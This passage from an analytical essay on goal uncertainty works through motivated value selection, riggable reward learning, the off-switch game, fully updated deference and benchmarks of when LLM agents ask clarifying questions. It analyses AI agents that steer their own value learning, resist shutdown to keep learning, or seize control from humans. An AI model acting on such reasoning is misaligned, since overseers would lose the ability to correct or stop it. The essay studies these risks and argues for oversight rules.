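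Some people may never find a settled answer, however long they reflect. Suppose the foundation's leader would conclude that hens matter if she read one book first, and that they don't if she read another first, and that no later argument would change her mind in either case. She then couldn't use the figure of 37,000 QALYs for perfect information. Switching grants would gain 3.7 million QALYs by the standards she'd hold if she came to care about hens, but lose 100,000 by those she'd hold if she didn't, and she can't use the formula to choose between those standards. She could still use it for other parts of her inquiry, such as whether hens feel pain, or whether her reasons for caring about dogs also apply to hens.

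She may then have to make up her mind without discovering anything. Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser compare some of life's largest choices to picking one of several identical cans of soup. Ruth Chang gives the will a bigger role. She argues that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, the person can commit herself to one option, which strengthens the reasons for it and makes her someone for whom it is the right choice. On Chang's account, someone who has committed herself to medicine has more reason to be a doctor than she had before, whereas a shopper who has picked a can has no reason to stay loyal to it.

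General resources can keep open a person's options for who to become. Kreps's formula works equally well whether Bob discovers his taste before he orders or simply makes up his mind. But someone who can choose her goal doesn't need to wait to discover it. In the example of the tool and the money, the money is worth 0.9 to her if she commits to a goal later, but she gets 1 if she commits today and buys the matching tool. She has a reason to hold money only if she isn't ready to commit, perhaps because she doesn't yet understand the options or because, as often happens, she can't summon conviction at will.

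While she waits, the way she accumulates wealth and position may also shape the values she settles on. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that the money will make him lose his ideals, and tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. By his present values, he would do better to give the inheritance away in advance than to keep it as an option. Jennifer Morton makes a similar point about elite universities, where students who had no wish to protect the elite may become part of it.

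### Steering towards the easy answer

An agent that can foresee how its values might change can also try to control the change. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, examines AI systems that learn their values from people while in operation. Such a system already has some values while it learns others, so it may avoid a question or ask whoever will give the answer that best suits its current values. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

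The main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if that is the right thing to produce. Before acting, it can ask its programmers, whose answer will settle which is right.

| How the agent reasons | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
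|---|---|---|
| It judges its later acts by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| It judges its later acts by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It uses its later values, but knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which have an even chance of being right and so are worth 1.5. The top row shows the ordinary value of information. After asking, the agent will produce either one cake or three deaths, and whichever it produces will be right, so asking is worth 2 on average. In the middle row, the agent expects to act the same way after asking, but gives each outcome only half credit because it is still unsure today. Asking is then worth 1, the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is less than the 1.5 from not asking. The agent stays ignorant so that its later self won't act on values that it only half shares.

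The bottom row is harder to fix. The agent knows that if it asked, it would hear "cake" and could then score only 1, but its values stay evenly split as long as it doesn't ask. If cakes were the easier thing to produce, it would make an effort to get the same answer.

Good's theorem relies on the rule that present beliefs should equal the average of expected later ones, and Armstrong's remedy applies the same rule to values. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" should already value cake. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics" and shows that the rule must hold given any fact, not just overall. Suppose an agent is evenly unsure whether to value cakes or deaths. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the harder, and it will find out which is which before it acts. A reliable source is about to reveal that the harder one is right. Because the agent doesn't yet know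 which is harder, its values don't move on average. But it expects a utility of 1.5 if it avoids the source and 1 if it listens.

People do this as well. A man may refuse to visit a slaughterhouse because he is sure he would never eat meat again if he went. If he thinks the visit would show him something true and important, by Armstrong's rule he should change his diet without going. He has a good reason to stay away only if he thinks the visit would change his mind without informing him.

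In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later defined two conditions for a learning process that an agent can't steer. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. The child would earn 10 points if the goal were banking, which is easy, and 1 point if it were medicine.

| What the parents would answer | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Type of process |
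|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same, with even chances of either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each separately, with even chances of either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change, on average, which goal it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on how the world already is, so that asking just reveals it. In the middle row, the child can't expect to gain by choosing one parent over the other, but whenever the parents would disagree, the child's goal still depends on which one it asks.

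The weaker condition, unriggability, isn't enough. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it does, it is equally likely to end up favouring white or black, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse its goal, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss on every goal it is considering just to push the outcome toward one of them.

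An uninfluenceable process prevents all of this, but someone has to specify, for every possible world, how likely each goal is to be the right one. This is hard for an engineer, and a person whose values are partly made rather than discovered can't do it, because some of the facts about which goals are right for her don't exist yet.

Armstrong also proposes compensating an agent whenever its values change. If it expected 10 points from keeping its old values and expects 3 from the new ones, it receives 7 when it switches, so it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. But it also has no reason to find out what its values are, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values. For example, it would buy the tool for today's goal even if it knew that its goal would change tomorrow.

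Agents that can steer what they learn about their own goals have little use for general resources. They can buy a tool first and then arrange to learn that its goal is their own, which gives them a payoff of 1 instead of the 0.9 they would get from money. Many people probably do something similar unintentionally, for example by asking only their colleagues whether their work is worthwhile. People with savings can be tempted in the same way, though less strongly, since a rich person may find it convenient to decide that she wants something money can buy.

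The problem also arises when the goal is somebody else's. The woman who shops for her neighbour could keep bringing cheap coffee until he came to prefer it, and then think she had discovered his taste when she had changed it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight accounts of what it would mean for an AI system to serve people whose preferences it can influence. Each account either tends to permit influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious.

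### When to stop reflecting

Even when there is an answer and nobody is steering, thinking takes time. Many people plan to decide once they are sure enough, say 90%, but by that rule someone who can never get beyond 60% would think forever. It is better to ask whether more thought could shift her confidence enough to change her choice. Suppose the student who is 60% sure she values medicine expects another month of reflection to leave her either 80% or 40% sure. At 40% she would switch to music, so the month is worth one point out of ten. If it would leave her 65% or 55% sure, she would choose medicine either way, so the month would be as useless as the personality test and she should enrol now despite her remaining doubt.

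Her own record is a fair guide to whether more thought will help. If her confidence has swung between 40% and 70% for a year without settling, her view next month will probably be no better than today's. But people get lopsided feedback on this, because they notice when they have thought for too long and nothing has changed, but rarely find out what they would have concluded if they had kept thinking.

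Deciding how long to think also seems to require thought, which can start a regress. Harris gives the example of Ada, who sets environmental policy. She knows how each policy would affect people now and in the future, but not how much weight future people should get. She could act on the weight she finds most plausible, or maximise expected value across all the possible weights. She needs another rule to choose between these two, and then a further rule to choose that one.

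Michael Zimmerman proposes reasoning as far up this ladder as one can and then maximising expected value at the highest level reached. Trammell showed that under certain strict conditions, the values a person gives an option at successive levels converge on a single number, which she can then use. One condition is that she must consider the same finite set of theories at every level.

Harris objects that both answers ask too much. Baxter, on his way to an important presentation, sees a five-cent coin on the pavement. If he can pick it up in two seconds, he earns the equivalent of $90 an hour, so it isn't obvious that he should leave it. But it would be ridiculous for him to work through higher and higher levels of theory until he missed the presentation. Peter, who sees a child drowning and is wearing new $300 shoes, has even less time to deliberate.

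Harris's solution combines the slogan "when forced, do your best" with the observation that every choice is forced. Baxter has three options: take the coin, leave it, or think some more. He should do whichever seems best given what he has considered so far. If he thinks for a while longer, he then faces the same three options again.

The process usually ends by itself. Thinking can't gain him more than the difference between his best and worst options, which is five cents here, and the expected gain shrinks as it becomes less likely that he'll change his mind. As he goes on, he either resolves his doubt or discovers that he isn't resolving it, and either way he has less reason to continue. Even an imaginary being that could reason without limit would have reason to stop if each step used a little energy, because otherwise it would eventually use up all the energy in the universe and have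 none left to act with.

Harris's principle works only if a person can tell what seems best to her now, and Harris concedes that someone who doubts the principle may face a new regress. The principle is also harder to apply to goals than to coins. Baxter knows he can't gain more than five cents, but a woman who doesn't know how much her candidate goals matter can't set a similar limit on what she would gain by thinking about them. She may have to rely on a rough estimate, which is probably still better than waiting for a perfect one.

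People unsure of their goals usually have a fourth option, which is to put the question aside and save. This makes sense if something other than their own thinking will answer it later, such as age, experience or other people's research. Otherwise it only postpones the guess. If neither reflection nor experience has moved the student in years, she should enrol in medicine now, because she should assume she will be just as torn at graduation.

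## Deferring to someone who knows the goal better

An agent pursuing someone else's goal can often ask what it is instead of working it out. The woman who shops for her neighbour can ring him and buy whatever he asks for. Some researchers want AI systems to work the same way. Such a system's goal would be to do whatever a human wants. Because it would be unsure what that is, it would have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

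### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea with one robot and one human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is.

Suppose the action is worth 10 points to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4.

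| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask a human who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Ask a human who errs 40% of the time | 6 | −4 | 2 |

A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth four points more than acting. That difference is the value of perfect information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result closely parallels the theorem that free information never hurts. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. If it wants what the human wants, it has no reason to prevent that decision, even when it is already fairly confident.

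The robot has to treat the human's decision whether to switch it off as evidence about its goal. If the human switched it off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, which is less than acting. Designers ordinarily leave this evidence out because they assume that the agent can't learn anything more about its goal, as in the case where Bob would never learn his taste.

Asking becomes less useful as the human makes more mistakes. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should ask only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. If the robot is 60% confident in that guess, asking stops helping once the human errs 40% of the time. At 99% confidence, it stops helping at an error rate of just 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the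 toddler an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

People are usually more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a human who allows an action worth *U* with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more mistakes. If she errs 10% of the time when ten points are at stake, she errs about 45% of the time when only one point is. The robot in the table should ask her about the first kind of decision but not the second, because at 60% confidence it is less likely to be wrong about a trivial matter than she is.

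They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from asking, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human has better judgement. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it for no reason. With a mean of 2, the same spread as in the table, and a human who never errs, the two terms are about 3.8 and 0.8, so asking her gains about 3 points.

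Making the robot as unsure as possible for the sake of safety makes it less useful. A robot that knows almost nothing about the human's preferences can't tell which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot does the most good when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too sure of itself to accept correction and one too unsure to help.

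*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a later version in which the human first sends a signal about what she wants, and the robot uses it to estimate her preferences. When she is less than fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, though, because a robot that is only slightly unsure may still trust itself more than it trusts her.

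### When the agent can find out for itself

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more about the goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might prefer to use those and decide for itself.

Suppose the robot could study the question alone. Studying would cost 0.2 points and leave it with a 5% chance of error.

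| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act on its present guess | 2 |
| Ask the human who errs 10% of the time | 5 |
| Stay in operation, study, then decide alone | 6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 5.3 |

The robot does best by its own estimate if it makes the decision itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the general problem. An agent unsure of its goal may defer for now, but if it expects to learn everything the humans could tell it, it has a reason to keep running until it has learned it all. After that, it has no reason to defer.

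In the example, a favourable result from its study would make the robot about 97% confident that the action was good. If the human then objected, and her mistakes were independent of the study's, its confidence would fall only to 76%, and it would still act. If the result were unfavourable and the human approved of the action, the robot would be about 42% confident, so it still wouldn't act. After the study, nothing she could say would change the robot's decision, just as the personality test couldn't change the student's choice of degree.

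The ability to keep operating and act later is a general resource, and its value depends on learning, just as money's did. Keeping control is worth 5.3 if the robot will learn, but only 2 if it will learn nothing, in which case deferring is better.

Arbital describes a case with three candidate goals. An agent begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch and concludes that the first goal was wrong. The other two now seem equally likely. Suppose the agent would achieve 1 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. If it guesses or splits its effort, it can expect 0.5. The humans know the right goal but are less capable, and would achieve 0.6 without the agent. If these were the only options, the agent would let them switch it off, even though it believes it is more capable than they are. But if it can keep running and learn which goal is right,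 it can expect to achieve nearly 1.

A wider range of candidate goals makes the agent's present guess worse. With ten equally likely goals, guessing is worth 0.1, so the agent would do better to defer even to humans who would achieve only 0.2. But learning the goal also becomes more valuable, because it raises the agent's result from 0.1 to nearly 1.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn its goal by observation. Arbital argues that this would also remove the reason to defer. The agent trusts the humans because it thinks their behaviour follows the true goal, which makes their behaviour evidence about that goal. If the agent believed it could learn nothing about the goal from their behaviour, it would have no reason to treat their decision to switch it off as evidence, and it would act on the average of its candidate goals.

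Even an agent that learns honestly has a reason to keep control. The agents in this argument don't steer their inquiry towards an easy answer, as agents do in motivated value selection.

### Whether the agent would be right

It isn't obvious from the numbers above that anything has gone wrong. The points measure value to the human, so if the robot's estimates are correct, she gets 5.3 instead of 5 because it didn't defer to her.

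Defenders of goal uncertainty therefore see the argument as a warning about the agent's list of candidate goals. In Arbital's example, what humans really want isn't on the list, so no amount of evidence can lead the agent to it. If the true goal is on the list, a capable agent should eventually find it. More capable agents should also be less likely to believe wrongly that people are better off while they stay in operation. On this view, an agent that refuses to stop after learning the right goal may be doing what people would want if they knew as much as it did.

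An agent can reason perfectly and still be wrong, because its conclusions depend on the rule it uses to learn from evidence. Suppose a shopping assistant treats everything the neighbour buys as a sign of what he likes. He always buys the cheapest coffee because he is short of money, so the assistant becomes surer every week that he loves it. If he asks for something better, the assistant may attribute the request to politeness. It has applied its rule correctly, and more data will only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

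To avoid this, the assistant needs a good account of how people's behaviour departs from their goals. Nobody has a complete one, and even with unlimited data, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, because they don't expect to solve this problem in time. The argument about updated deference matters to them because it shows that they would still have to solve it if they relied only on making the AI uncertain about its goals.

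Goal uncertainty may still be useful for a while. Agents may remain far from having learned all they can, and research on human mistakes may keep pace with the agents well enough for people to be happy with what the agents do. Designers could also let a system learn as much as possible, inspect what it has learned, and only then deploy it with whatever uncertainty remains. But some of the worst outcomes have little to do with this kind of uncertainty. It is already obvious that people don't want an AI system to kill everyone, so a system that did so would probably not have been confused about their preferences.

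Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that the approach will work. Russell points out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the agent should ask before doing that too, unless it is certain that the human would allow it. This seems right when the agent's study might do harm, for example by using scarce resources. But if the agent believes its study is harmless, it will regard an order to stop as a mistake, and Russell's reply gives it no reason to obey.

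Yudkowsky answers that the agent will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee that moment and will protect its ability to act on what it learns. Russell replies that a slightly wrong final goal could still be very good for people, who would probably be much better off with 99.9% of what they wanted than without the agent's help. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule that reliably found human values would solve the problem, but doubts that anyone can state one. He thinks any rule now known would lead to a goal far from what people want.

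Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nothing would correct. The robot example suggests the same. The robot's 5% chance of error is its own estimate. If its study is actually wrong 30% of the time, deciding alone is worth 6 − 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, well below the 5 it would get by asking. The robot should keep the decision only if its true error rate is below 8%, and it can't check this by comparing its conclusions with one another.

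### Certain and uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always take power away from others, an especially worrying form of instrumental convergence. The paper also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley sees the same pattern in politics, where totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty.

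The off-switch game gives the first conjecture some support. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking and loses something if the human ever errs. But this shows only that the robot has no reason to defer. Taking power from people usually has drawbacks for the agent, which the game leaves out. Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing suggests that an agent may have a use for more control and still not find it worth pursuing.

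The second conjecture holds up less well. The robot that would rather study alone is quite uncertain, with odds of only 60 to 40, and it wants to keep control because it is uncertain and expects to learn. Eckersley's exception might cover this case, since a human who can switch the robot off threatens nearly every goal it might turn out to have. But the exception would then apply to anyone with an off switch, so the conjecture would offer the least reassurance about how the robot would treat those people, which is what people worry about most.

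Eckersley may mean a different kind of uncertainty. The paper starts from proofs in population ethics that certain plausible principles can't all be true. For example, one principle may rank world A above B, another B above C, and a third C above A. If an agent expresses its doubt as probabilities, it must give at least one of these rankings a probability of two-thirds or less. In a cycle of *n* steps, at least one principle must have a chance of 1/*n* or more of being violated. More evidence won't remove this doubt unless the agent gives up one of the principles.

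The conjecture still fails if the agent's doubt is permanent and it maximises expected value. Such an agent acts on the average of its possible objectives, so by Eckersley's first conjecture it should seek to disempower others. Whether or not it will learn more, it defers only while it thinks someone else knows the goal better than it does now or soon will.

Agents that don't maximise expected value may behave differently. Eckersley also considers objectives that leave some options unranked, so the objective doesn't settle which of them the agent should choose. The agent could then do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, ask a human or do research to settle the choice. Eckersley considers none of these ideal. Asking a human means deferring, whereas research may let the agent decide without the human.

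Eckersley also suggests that an agent should take the option most likely to be best only if that option leads by some margin, and otherwise ask. If the required lead were 30 percentage points, the robot in the example would ask, because 60% is only 20 points ahead of 40%, even though it expected to do slightly better by studying alone. But if it had already done the study, it would be at least 93% sure whatever the result, and would no longer ask. A rule like this can delay when an agent starts relying on itself, but it doesn't prevent it.

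### Whether language models ask

Most current AI agents are language models, which don't start with a list of possible goals and calculate the value of asking. Astral Codex Ten notes that the usual way of training AI systems offers no obvious way to include uncertainty about a goal, though Russell replies that this applies only to systems built on deep learning. Experiments can still test whether agents follow the theory's recommendation to ask more when asking is less burdensome, when they are less sure what the user wants, and when a mistake would do more harm.

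In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted important details from complete instructions for long computer tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. A second language model played the user and answered questions only about the deleted details. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on all the tasks in one set of 100 with complete instructions. With incomplete instructions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of them without asking and on 78% when it could ask. How often models asked varied widely. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its trials on this set, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of coding tasks.

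To vary the cost of asking, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user.

| The user's situation | Questions in 300 trials | Gain from asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 |

Benefit here means the increase in the average share of each task completed correctly. When the user was busy, the model asked fewer than half as many questions as it asked a waiting user, but kept about two-thirds of the benefit. The extra 142 questions it asked a waiting user each added, on average, less than half as much as those it asked a busy one, as one would expect if it asked the most useful questions first. But its instructions specified more or less directly when to ask, so it may have been following them rather than weighing the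 benefit of each question against the disruption to the user.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how uncertainty and stakes affect coding agents. It gave them 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old files, with 32 versions of each. The versions kept the task the same but varied how clearly they described the intended action, how clearly they identified the thing to change, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one where it couldn't be undone.

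The five combinations of model and software asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. They asked more often as the target became less clear, but far too rarely to prevent mistakes. Among the runs in which agents acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the target was unique, compared with only 8.6% when it was least clear.

Higher stakes barely changed how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would spread. This fits the theory poorly, because if the robot's action could gain or lose 100 points instead of 10, asking a perfectly informed human would be worth 40 points instead of 4, while the drawback of asking would stay the same. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, whereas a warning of danger doesn't identify which fact is missing.

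The experiment may understate how often these agents would ask at work, because they ran in a fully autonomous mode that didn't require confirmation for each action. How often an agent asks also depends partly on whether its tools make asking easy. One model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs with its developer's own software and in 10.5% with another program.

An experiment with newer models suggests that agents ask more readily when they are stuck than when they might be doing something wrong. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred the goal, context or rules of 48 tasks and tested five models with four kinds of software, in 20,160 runs. On average, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of incompletely specified tasks with three kinds of software and in 26.6% with the fourth. They finished only 13.8% of tasks when the goal was missing. They finished 77.5% when the rules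 were missing, but followed the unstated rules in only 4.7% of runs.

Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. They estimated that answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. An agent can finish the job without noticing that it doesn't know what it mustn't touch, but it can hardly overlook not knowing what to produce.

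Even agents built to consult the user often fail to ask necessary questions. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 everyday tasks that require consulting the user, such as returning a shirt when the user has bought several. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it received all the user's knowledge in advance and 12.8% when the user refused to share any. When it had to ask, it completed 41.8%, on a slightly stricter measure that also required it to ask every necessary question. In the tasks they failed, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions.

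Some developers now train models to ask better questions by rewarding them for the information they obtain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards questions that recover missing details. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked a question. This training should reduce guessing, but the rewards don't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so they may not correct the weakness that Ji and colleagues found.

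### Rules that don't depend on who knows best

Developers can also tell an AI system to accept oversight whether or not it thinks the humans know better. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The first item in the company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, is that models should be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI "during the current phase of development". This covers oversight in general, so it is broader than a rule about when to ask a user for missing details.

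Such a rule differs from the incentive to defer in the off-switch game, which lasts only while the agent thinks the human is the better judge. A model that follows the rule should still accept correction after it has studied a question and become confident of the answer. Writing down the rule doesn't ensure that training will reliably produce a model that follows it.

The robot example gives a rough idea of when the rule helps. Making the robot defer loses 0.3 points if its study really has a 5% error rate, but gains 2.2 points if the true rate is 30%. Its designers should therefore impose the rule if they think there is more than a 12% chance that the true rate is 30%. A robot that agreed with them about that chance would defer without the rule. But a robot that overrates its study is also likely to underrate the chance that it has done so, so its designers might not want to leave the decision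 to the robot.
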